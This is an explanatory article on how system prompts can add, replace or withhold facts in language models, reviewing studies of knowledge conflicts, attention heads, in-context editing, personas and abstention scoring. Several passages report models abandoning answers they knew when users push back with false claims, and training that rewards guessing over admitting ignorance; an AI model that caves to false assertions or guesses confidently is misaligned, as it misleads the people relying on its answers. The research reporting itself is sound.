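# Limits of prompting for controlling the factual outputs of language models

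## How a model produces a factual claim and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who holds an office, which helpline to call or where a building stands. The company or public body that deploys a chatbot, called its operator, often wants to influence the answers. It may want the chatbot to mention an event from last week, or to stop recommending a telephone number that no longer works. The operator could change the model itself, but the easiest method is to add the information or instruction to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This takes minutes, requires no access to the inside of the model, and can be undone by deleting a sentence. How much a prompt can change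 the answers depends on how the model produces factual claims.

### From text to answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary, each one a candidate for the next place in the text. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model that has seen ordinary writing gives most of the probability to "Paris" and a little to everything else. The software picks a token (the most probable one, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

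p(answer | context; weights) = p(a₁ | c; θ) × p(a₂ | c, a₁; θ) × … × p(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁; θ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. The context, c, is all the text the model reads before it answers. The weights, θ, are numbers, usually billions of them. The developer set them during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model gave high probability to the words that actually come next in a huge collection of documents. The answer depends only on c, θ and the random draw. The model has no table of facts to consult and no separate step that checks whether the answer is true. A chatbot with web search works the same way, because the software pastes the search results into c.

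A language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it at every layer. In the type of model that Meng and colleagues describe, each layer adds an attention term and a feed-forward term to the old vector. The model computes the attention term from the vectors of earlier tokens, so this term carries information from elsewhere in the text. It computes the feed-forward term at the token's own position. Both computations use the weights, but a sentence about Rome at the top of a prompt can affect the last token only through attention. The sentence's contribution adds to what the weights contribute about the Eiffel Tower but does not erase it, so the model may still give the answer it would have given without the sentence.

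A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights, with no help from the prompt. Many papers call this "parametric knowledge", since weights are also called parameters. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Eiffel Tower, its location, and Paris. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) gives the standard way to check whether a model has stored a fact, which is to ask "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" and see whether "Paris" is the most probable output.

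Stored knowledge stops growing when training ends. For example, a model trained before the 2026 Winter Olympics has no final medal table in its weights (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June for the successor. Coverage thins out in the last weeks before a cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for months afterwards. The weights also don't contain today's date. Anthropic leaves a slot for it in the prompt, which the software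 fills in.

### Who writes the context, and why instructions work

A chatbot's context begins with the system prompt, which the operator writes and the user usually does not see. The user's message follows, along with any documents the software has retrieved and, as the conversation goes on, the model's own earlier replies. The software joins all this into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each part begins. An operator with a handful of facts to convey seldom runs out of space. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a context window (the most text the model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens.

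A model trained only on documents continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question about the Eiffel Tower, a second quiz question is a plausible continuation. Developers therefore train the model further on example conversations in which a helpful reply follows a request, and then reward the replies that human or automated graders prefer. Some examples contain a system prompt with rules and a reply that follows them. After this instruction training, a reply that does what the text asks is the probable continuation.

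The operator's instruction is therefore just additional text in c, and it works to the extent that training has shaped θ to make the model likely to follow it. Unlike a command in a programming language, it is not enforced by any part of the software.

A prompt can affect a factual claim in two ways. The operator can assert something ("The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome"), and because later sentences in a document tend to agree with earlier ones, the assertion alone makes "Rome" more probable. Or the operator can give an order ("Treat the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome"), which relies on the model's training to follow instructions. The results can differ, since a model might follow the order as it would the rules of a game but correct the assertion as a mistake.

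In-context editing changes a model's answer about a fact by putting the new fact in the prompt, often with examples. In the notation of Youssef and colleagues, the operator puts an editing text before the question, which changes the most probable answer from the old object to the new one without changing the model. Removing the text restores the old answer. Weight editing (a calculated change to selected weights) and fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) change θ and leave c the same.

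### Four things an operator may want

"Controlling the facts" covers at least four kinds of request: adding a fact the model lacks, replacing one it has, withholding one, and having the model admit that it does not know. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the 9 November system prompt for one of the company's chat models, includes all four kinds of request.

Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026. In June, Anthropic suspended access to two of its other models for nineteen days because of US export controls. The company put the dates into the prompt, noting that Claude has them "only from this notice". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the paragraph is meant to prevent wrong answers about the suspension. Adding a fact like this is the easy case, because the weights contain no conflicting answer and the model only has to repeat what the prompt says. *Believe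 It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats events after the cutoff as a separate category because no training data contradicts them and they are often plausible to the model from the start. But the weights also cannot supply details that the notice leaves out, so Anthropic has the model refer people to a linked statement for those.

The same prompt instructs the model to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline, which no longer exists. Here the weights very probably do contain a competing answer, learned from years of web pages that recommended NEDA. Researchers call this disagreement between the context and the model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between supplementing what a model has learned and overwriting it.

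Some facts are harder to replace than others. Slocum and colleagues sort their invented facts by plausibility, as a rough guide to how difficult each will be to implant. A golfer's supposed refusal to join a rival tour contradicts only some news reports. The claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane seems plausible until someone considers the chemistry. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts basic science everywhere, and an Eiffel Tower in Rome surely belongs near that end of the scale. Such a fact also leaves many questions open, such as whether an inverse cube law changes the length of the year, or whether Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome or somebody moved it there. The operator has written only one sentence, so the model must fill in the rest from weights that describe the real world. Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing several paragraphs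 about a world in which the new fact is true.

A prompt can also tell a model to withhold a fact. For example, if a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter drug to give a child and the model cannot find the product's label, Anthropic instructs it to give no number "from memory". The number remains in the weights. The prompt offers no competing answer and only makes one kind of reply less likely, and it has to do so however the question is asked. An operator who wanted to hide where the Eiffel Tower stands would also need the model to decline questions about the river beneath it and the nearest metro station, since one slip would reveal the location. The instruction may also have to name what it is meant to hide, which puts the secret into the context. Unlearning is the corresponding method for changing the weights, and it aims to stop the model from producing certain private or harmful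 information. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) counts it as a relative of knowledge editing.

Admitting ignorance is also difficult because the formula above returns probabilities for every question, including those that nothing in the training data could answer. If a user asks for the mayor of a town that does not exist, some surnames will still be more probable than others. Meng and colleagues warn in their work on editing that a model will guess plausible facts that have no basis in evidence. The operator needs "I don't know" to become the likely answer exactly where stored knowledge is missing, but cannot list those places. Anthropic can write a rule about dates because it knows the training cutoff. For the rest, it instructs Claude Fable 5.1 in general terms to say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing". That instruction depends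 on the model's ability to distinguish recall from a guess, which has to come from the weights.

The operator supplies less information for each successive task. When adding or replacing a fact, the operator supplies the answer; when withholding one, only the topic; and when dealing with the model's ignorance, often not even the topic. This does not imply a fixed ranking of difficulty, and replacing a telephone number may well be easier than hiding one.

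### How to tell whether it worked

Suppose an operator writes "Treat the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome" in the system prompt. The example comes from Meng and colleagues, who used it for a change to the model's weights. It is useful because readers know the true answer and can easily see which other answers should change.

Reliability is success on the exact question. If the new answer is meant to be Rome, the model should say "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers score this in different ways, and Pohl and colleagues describe three. The first counts a success if "Rome" is more probable than "Paris". A model that gave Rome 3% and Paris 2% would pass, though it would probably write something else. The second is stricter and requires each token of the new answer to be the most probable one at its position. The third searches the text the model writes for the right word,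 but it can count a word that doesn't answer the question. In one of their cases, a model had to complete a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the search found "Rome" in a later sentence about his birthplace.

Generality is whether a change to a model's factual answer carries over beyond the exact question. If a model has been changed to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, older definitions, such as the one Pohl and colleagues quote, require only that it still answer "Rome" when the question is reworded, for example as "Which city would I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" Wang and colleagues also include questions whose answers depend on the changed fact, and that broader definition is the useful one here. When asked for the airport nearest the tower, the model should name one of Rome's. Slocum and colleagues go further and set tasks that never mention the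 fact, such as planning a weekend in Rome, where the itinerary should include the tower.

Specificity, which some papers call locality, means that a change leaves unrelated answers as they were. For example, the model still places the Louvre in Paris. Specificity is judged against the unedited model's answers rather than the truth, so if the model was already wrong about another museum, a perfectly specific change leaves it wrong.

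The border between generality and specificity is not always clear. For example, *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) has raters judge a passage about the tower together with one about the Champ de Mars, the park at its foot. The text is consistent if it puts both in Rome or both in Paris, but the Paris version contradicts the edit. Logic does not determine whether the park moves with the tower, so an operator who cares would have to specify where the park is in the prompt.

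Each of these tests is easy to pass alone. A model that answered "Rome" to every question about a place would be reliable and general but useless, and a model on which the prompt had no effect would be perfectly specific. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, 3 / (1/R + 1/G + 1/S), which is low if any one score is low. With 100% for reliability and generality and 10% for specificity, the ordinary average is 70%, while the harmonic mean is 25%.

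Two further tests matter for a chatbot in use. The first is robustness to challenge, which is whether the model keeps its answer when the user doubts it. The user may write "Are you sure?", argue the point over several turns, or ask the model to think again. The model then computes its second answer from a longer context that includes its first answer and the objection, and the operator wrote only the opening part of that context. A reply such as "You're right, it is in Paris" fails the test. Many people would welcome that failure, but they would feel differently if a user talked Claude out of the export-control notice, which is true.

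Persistence means that a change still holds in the next conversation. A new conversation starts from the same weights and a fresh context, so if a user rather than the operator had told the model that the tower was in Rome, the model would place it in Paris again in the next conversation. A system prompt persists only because the software sends it again each time. Memory features are a partial exception, because they supply stored text to later conversations, but they don't change the weights. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe one that works across the company's chat and office products and lets users edit or delete each remembered item. A prompt can also outlast an edit to the weights. When someone switches models in the middle of a conversation, which Anthropic allows, the new model receives the text in the context but not any edit to the old model's weights.

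## Stating a fact in the prompt against what the model has learned

When an operator writes "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" in a prompt, Rome competes with the model's stored answer, Paris, and the model is more likely to reply with the city it scores higher. The same competition between prompt and stored knowledge determines whether a chatbot uses the documents its search tool has found. Some researchers have looked for this competition inside the model, and others have counted how often the model gives each answer.

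### How the two answers compete inside the model

World capitals make a convenient test because each question has one stored answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired every country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, answered with the city stated in the prompt 26% of the time and with the real capital 43%.

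To see where the answer comes from, it helps to know that a model first computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens,

p(London) / p(Warsaw) = e^(score of London − score of Warsaw)

A lead of 1 therefore makes London about 2.7 times as probable as Warsaw, and a lead of 3 about 20 times. Since each layer adds its terms to a running vector, and the scores come from the final vector, researchers can estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the lead. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, each with its own weights. Yu and colleagues measured the contribution of each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b. Some heads consistently favoured the city in the prompt ("in-context heads"), and others favoured the learned one ("memory heads").

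They then changed the strength of individual heads while the model was running. Reversing and slightly weakening the output of one memory head raised the share of answers that gave the city stated in the prompt from 26% to 86%, and lowered the share that gave the real capital to 4%. Turning the same head up raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy: Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall* (2026) points to the same asymmetry. Yu and colleagues suggest that facts are stored largely in the feed-forward layers, so adjusting attention alone can do little to retrieve them. The memory head also mainly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on questions about other subjects.

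*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traced both routes in more detail with prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In copying, some attention heads at the last word attend to "Google", which followed the same phrase earlier, and raise its score. Recall takes a longer route, in which feed-forward layers add associated attributes to the vector for "iPhone" and later attention layers carry "Apple" to the end of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, the scores for the two answers diverged after about the fifth layer, and the copied answer scored higher in 96% of 10,000 examples.

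The heads that favoured Apple also attended to "Google", and lowered its score. Two of these heads accounted for about 70% of the network's total effect against the stated answer. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied those two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. So in this model, the stored fact prevails mainly when something suppresses the copied answer.

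Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small could correctly answer only 5,179 of the 10,000 questions it was supposed to be able to answer, and built cleaner sets. The main findings held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. But many of the subjects contained their own answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does, and adjusting attention heads worked mostly on those. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

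They also changed the second half of the prompt into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). This change alone raised GPT-2 small's rate of true answers from 5% to 50%. Much of the copying in the original experiment therefore occurred because the model was completing a repeated sentence. An operator's prompt followed by a user's question seldom creates that kind of repetition.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find influential heads in three recent small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with three to four billion parameters. They estimated how far a small change in each head would move the model between the answer stated in the prompt and the one it had learned. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt reduced the share of stated answers by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points, while suppressing randomly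 chosen late heads had almost no effect. These figures are for the models before instruction training. After that training, largely the same heads mattered, but their strengths had changed. All these models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the evidence is stronger for a general competition between copying from the prompt and recalling learned facts than for any claim that a few heads decide the outcome.

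### How often the prompt wins

The first studies of behaviour seemed to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares two of them in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question in a passage with a wrong name. Seven models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead gave models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models adopted it about 96% of the time.

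Jeripity Venkata explains this by the coherence of the passage. If someone changes only the word "Paris" in an article about the Eiffel Tower, the article still mentions the Seine and the Champ de Mars, which point to Paris. A passage written from scratch about a tower in Rome has no such clues.

Pandere and colleagues tested this by presenting the same false fact in two ways. One was a single sentence, "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The other was a passage that added that Messi was a professional who had entered the NBA and won fame on the court. The instruction-trained models gave the false answer in 22% to 37% of cases after the single sentence and in 88% to 99% after the passage. Before instruction training, the models gave the false answer in 65% to 87% of cases after the single sentence. Training had made them more resistant to a bare false statement but hardly more resistant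 to a well-written one.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) confirmed the effect of coherence much more widely, in 31 open models ranging from the small ones that Yu and colleagues used to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The tests covered capitals, athletes' sports, authors, company founders, headquarters and official languages. In every model, a passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim produced more false answers than a single sentence did, with a median increase of 19 points. The effect of training was less consistent. It made the Ministral Instruct models give stored answers more often, by 21 points on average, but made the Qwen3 models give them less often, by 13 points.

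For commercial models, the best evidence comes from Jeripity Venkata's own experiment. It used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and the people behind them, sorted into three equal groups by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Page views served as a proxy for how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. Each question was paired with one confident false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. In one version, the prompt contained both the false sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question unaided, then the user wrote that a new source disagreed, added the false sentence and asked again. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

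| Model | Sentence alone, best-known facts | After the model's own answer, least-known facts | After the model's own answer, best-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models adopted nearly all the stated facts. When a model had already given its own answer, how well it had learned the original fact made a large difference in every model except Gemini. An operator is therefore likely to have more trouble replacing a famous telephone number than an obscure one, especially if the chatbot has already given the old number in the same conversation.

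Without any false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of the cases behind these figures they had no correct knowledge to give up. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the result for the strongest models. In a further version, which only told the model what it had answered before, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 93% and 98%, respectively, of the cases where they had known the true one. A more serious limitation for an operator is that Jeripity Venkata put every false sentence in the user's message and used no system prompt.

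A single sentence nearly always succeeded here, but it succeeded in at most 37% of cases with the instruction-trained models of Pandere and colleagues. The models here were larger and the facts were different, but the form of the question could be enough to explain the gap. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, after the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital when the prompt ended in "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but preferred it in 95% of cases when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A percentage from one of these experiments therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt, not the model's general tendency to accept statements in its prompt.

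Some patterns still hold. Larger models tend to favour stored answers, which makes sense because they have stored more of them. The familiarity effect that Yu and colleagues found with capitals also appeared in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Repeating a statement in the prompt makes a model much more likely to follow it. In the Pythia models, stating the false capital twice brought its share to between 85% and 97%, and further repetitions added little.

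Surrounding text also affects the answer, though less predictably. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, for no obvious reason, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model. In the Pythia models, true statements about other countries' capitals consistently weakened the effect of the false one, so a correction may be less effective in a long list of similar facts.

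There is less evidence on the effect of plausibility. Llama 4 Maverick resisted some absurd claims, such as that an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In a study by Sun and colleagues that Jeripity Venkata cites, a highly plausible conflicting text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 34% on questions that called for its own knowledge. Both results suggest that plausible falsehoods are more likely to override what a model has learned. However, Ortu and colleagues found that models favoured the true answer more often when the true and false answers were similar words, and a similar word is usually a plausible substitute. Their models were small and had no instruction training, so they may have confused similar words where a larger model would evaluate the claim.

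### Retrieved documents

Search results are also part of the context, so a sentence from a news article competes with the model's stored knowledge just as a sentence from the operator does. An article that reports a new prime minister has to override the name the model learned, although Wang and colleagues class retrieval as a way to supplement learned knowledge.

Two features help retrieved text override what a model has learned. It is usually connected prose, the form that worked best in the experiments above, and there is often a lot of it. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave their memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. But when the passages disagree, models tend to give the answer that matches what they have already learned. A search that returns one recent article and five outdated ones could therefore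 lead the chatbot to give the outdated answer, because that answer is both more common in the results and already in the weights.

Even irrelevant text can stop a model from using an answer it has learned. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024), also cited by Jeripity Venkata, this happened with six models in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question.

A model that readily accepts corrections from documents will also accept false ones, unless something in the prompt or its training helps it tell true from false. Pandere and colleagues gave models false passages about Messi, and the models accepted them about as readily as one would want them to accept a true report. It is unclear how well such invented passages predict what happens with real search results. Hagström and colleagues (2025), whom Jeripity Venkata cites on this point, found that lessons from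 artificial conflicts do not transfer reliably.

### In-context editing

So far the prompt has only stated the new fact. Zheng and colleagues (2023) added worked examples that show the model when to use it and when not to. Their method, the original form of in-context editing, builds a prompt from the new fact and 32 examples, called demonstrations. For the Eiffel Tower it would go roughly like this:

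1. The prompt states the new fact: the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome.
2. "Copy" demonstrations repeat the fact in the form of a question and answer, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" leads to "Rome".
3. "Update" demonstrations ask for it in other words, so that "To see the Eiffel Tower, visitors travel to" also leads to "Rome".
4. "Retain" demonstrations give neighbouring facts that should stay the same, so that "The Louvre is in the city of" leads to "Paris".
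5. The user's question comes last, and the model continues the pattern.

The copy demonstrations are for reliability, the update demonstrations for generality and the retain demonstrations for specificity. Youssef and colleagues show why the retain demonstrations are needed. They re-ran the method on 1,000 invented facts from CounterFact, a standard collection for testing edits, and compared it with a prompt that contained only the new fact. The table below gives their results for Llama 3 8B. In the first two columns of figures, success means the new answer was more probable than the old one. For neighbouring facts, it means the true answer remained more probable than the new one.

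| Prompt | Exact question | Reworded question | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 7.5% | 9.8% | 89.4% |
| New fact alone | 100% | 89.4% | 49.4% |
| New fact and 32 demonstrations | 100% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| New fact and persuasion tokens | 100% | 99.8% | 88.6% |

The bare statement worked perfectly on the exact question, but it also made the model rank the new answer above the true one for about half of the neighbouring facts. A model that has read "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" may give "Rome" too much weight when someone asks about the Louvre, because the question resembles the statement and the copying heads have only one city to copy. An operator who tests a new line in a system prompt by asking only the question it concerns would miss this. The demonstrations prevented most of these errors on Llama 3. On the older GPT-J, they raised the score for neighbouring facts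 from 53% to 77%, close to the 83% it scored without any edit.

The full prompt is long, averaging 959 tokens for a single fact, and someone has to write new demonstrations for each fact. Three lines of work from 2026 try to improve on this.

Youssef and colleagues compress the demonstrations into "persuasion tokens", new tokens with no meaning in ordinary language that stand before and after the new fact. They adjust only the vectors that represent these tokens, not the model's weights, until the short prompt produces nearly the same probabilities as the long one. For neighbouring facts, they instead train the tokens to reproduce the unedited model's probabilities, which is probably why the tokens outperform the demonstrations. The prompt shrinks to 58 tokens, and the model answers more than five times as fast. Training the tokens took about fifteen and a half hours for one model, and the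 researchers calculate that the faster answers make up for this time after 398,000 questions.

Training the tokens requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a chatbot from a provider generally does not have. Multiple edits in one prompt also interfere with each other. With 100 other edits between the new fact and the question, Llama 3 still gave the new answer every time, but its score on neighbouring facts dropped from 90% to 75%.

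Wang and colleagues keep the demonstrations but let a small separate program choose them. It builds the prompt step by step, each time adding a copy, update or retain demonstration or deciding to stop. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out different prompts and receives a reward for each result. An earlier system of this kind rewarded only success on the edited question. It learned to throw out the retain demonstrations, because they take up space and pull the model back towards its old answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the model fails on a reworded question and another when a neighbouring fact changes:

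reward = success on the edited question − λ₁ × failure on the reworded question − λ₂ × failure on the neighbouring fact

λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each failure is penalised. Compared with the earlier system, this raised specificity from 41% to 63% and reliability from 87% to 91% on Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over five runs, while generality fell from 79% to 78%. The chooser also worked on Mistral 7B without new training. However, a specificity of 63% is still poor, because more than a third of the neighbouring facts come out wrong. Wang and colleagues think this may be close to the best that prompting can achieve.

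In the third approach, the model writes out its reasoning from the new fact to the answer. This should help with questions such as which airport is nearest the tower, where the new fact is only the first step. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train the model on about 3,000 examples of such reasoning and then on a larger set with rewards for correct answers. They store the new facts outside the model and retrieve the most relevant one for each question. With this method, Llama 3 8B reached 94% on the exact question in CounterFact, 90% on reworded ones and 94% on neighbouring facts, compared with 90%, 74% and 52% for the 2023 method in the same experiment.

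Those last figures are well below what Youssef and colleagues obtained with the same method, so the gains within each study are more informative than comparisons between the studies. The new method also did worse on one measure. On a different set of questions, the trained Llama 3 kept only 73% of its unrelated answers, while the 2023 method kept all of them.

When Fu and colleagues left out the training, success on the exact question fell to between 55% and 62% across three models. Most of the benefit came from changing the weights, even though the new facts stayed in the prompt. An operator who can only write prompts would get results closer to the lower figures, and would do better with ordinary demonstrations.

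### Facts from after the cutoff

The evidence mostly supports treating facts from after the training cutoff as the easy case, because the model has learned no conflicting answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, when the prompt contained no false statement, their smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test. When the prompt supplied a false author, these models almost never produced the real one, because they had not learned it. Jeripity Venkata cites similar results from another group, in which models relied on the prompt for new items and on stored knowledge for facts they held with high confidence.

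But many recent facts do conflict with something the model has learned, because they replace an older fact of the same kind. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina won it in 2022 and remained champions until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. The result of that final is new to a model trained before it, but the model has already learned from four years of articles that Argentina are the world champions. A new president or the newest iPhone likewise replaces one the model has learned about.

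Whether the question had an answer before the cutoff is therefore a more useful test than whether the event came after it. Anthropic's notice about its suspended models, described earlier, is an easy case because there was no suspension to know about before June 2026. An election result can be either kind, since the model may have no stored answer to "Who won the November election?" but certainly has one to "Who is the president?"

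It is less clear how strongly a model will keep its learned answer despite the prompt when the fact concerns an office-holder or champion. Jeripity Venkata asked about facts that stay the same, such as who directed a film, and found that the subject's popularity predicted how strongly the model kept its learned answer, while the number of edits to the subject's database entry did not. Marjanović and colleagues (2024) studied facts that change or are disputed and found that the number of edits was the better predictor. Facts about office-holders and champions are closer to the second group, so an operator cannot assume that the problem will arise only with famous ones.

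The wording of the update also matters. "Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final" names both teams, and the model has to infer which one is the champion. "Spain are the world champions" puts the right word where the copying heads can copy it. The evidence above suggests that a short connected paragraph that also mentions the final and the date should work even better.

A prompt could also say that Argentina are no longer champions, but the model may then repeat the name it was meant to avoid. Fouilhé and colleagues tried prompts that denied a false answer ("The capital of Poland is not London") instead of asserting it. In Pythia-12B, the denial cut the share of answers that favoured London by 42 points. In the smallest Pythia model it made little difference, and the model kept copying the word that the prompt had ruled out. Larger models handle this better, and current chatbots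 are far larger than either. Still, Anthropic's instruction about the eating disorder helplines has to name the one that closed, and an operator who writes a similar correction should check that the old name does not reappear in the answers.

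## Instructions to be accurate, admit uncertainty or disregard knowledge

An operator cannot foresee every mistake a chatbot will make, so system prompts often contain general instructions as well as particular facts. Examples are "You are an expert", "Say so if you don't know" and "Answer as if it were 2018". These instructions can only change how the model uses the facts it has stored, or how readily it accepts what a user tells it, because they don't put the answer the operator wants into the context.

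### Asking for accuracy

The training data contain good and bad answers to the same questions. A geographer and a ten-year-old may both have written about the height of Mont Blanc, so a prompt such as "You are an expert geographer", which makes expert writing more probable, might also make the right figure more probable. This only works if the model has learned the right figure. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it often hasn't, and telling it to be accurate does not supply them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model trained only on documents should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

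In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested whether assigning a model a persona, or role, in the prompt improves its factual answers. They tried 162 roles, including lawyer and mother, on nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The test used 2,410 multiple-choice questions on 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. No role gave significantly better accuracy than the question alone. Most made no measurable difference, and a few lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" for one Mistral model. Roles that matched the question's subject did only slightly better than roles that didn't.

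For many questions, at least one role led to the right answer, and picking the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly. But with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some role will pick the right option by luck. When Zheng and colleagues trained programs to predict the best role, the programs often did no better than choosing a role at random.

Personas do change the answers, though. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested seven models with 162 personas and with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and on every set of questions. Papers still disagree on whether expert roles help on balance. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while a 2026 paper is titled *Expert Personas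 Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. *Principled Personas* also found that irrelevant details in the role, such as a name or a colour, frequently made the answers worse, even in the largest models. An operator may still want a persona for its tone, but has little reason to expect it to make the facts more accurate.

Instructions about style can do more harm. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 leading models with either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for brevity, such as "Answer this question in a few words". Some questions came from satirical articles, including one that asked which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. A good reply has to explain that the story is a joke, which is hard to do in a few words, while "Italy" fits easily. The request for brevity significantly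 weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

Asking for brevity also leaves a model less room to work out an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than the prompt, but an operator who forbids commentary prevents an ordinary model from trying to spell the word out. Written reasoning would not supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

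### When an answer is worth the risk

If a model lacks a fact, the best it can do is decline to answer or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

An instruction to answer "if you know" does not state how sure the model should be. The model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and no natural threshold separates a probable answer from a known one. Training also favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only gain points on such a test, so training a model to score well also trains it to guess.

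They propose writing the scoring rule into the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives

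p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t > 0

so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, and with t at 0.9 it costs 9. At 0.75 it costs 3, though the paper misprints this as 2.

A hypothetical example shows what an operator gains and loses when a model declines to answer questions it is unsure about. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30, and a 10% chance on the other 30. The table gives the expected results if the model answers every question, only those where its chance of being right is above 50%, or only those where it is above 75%.

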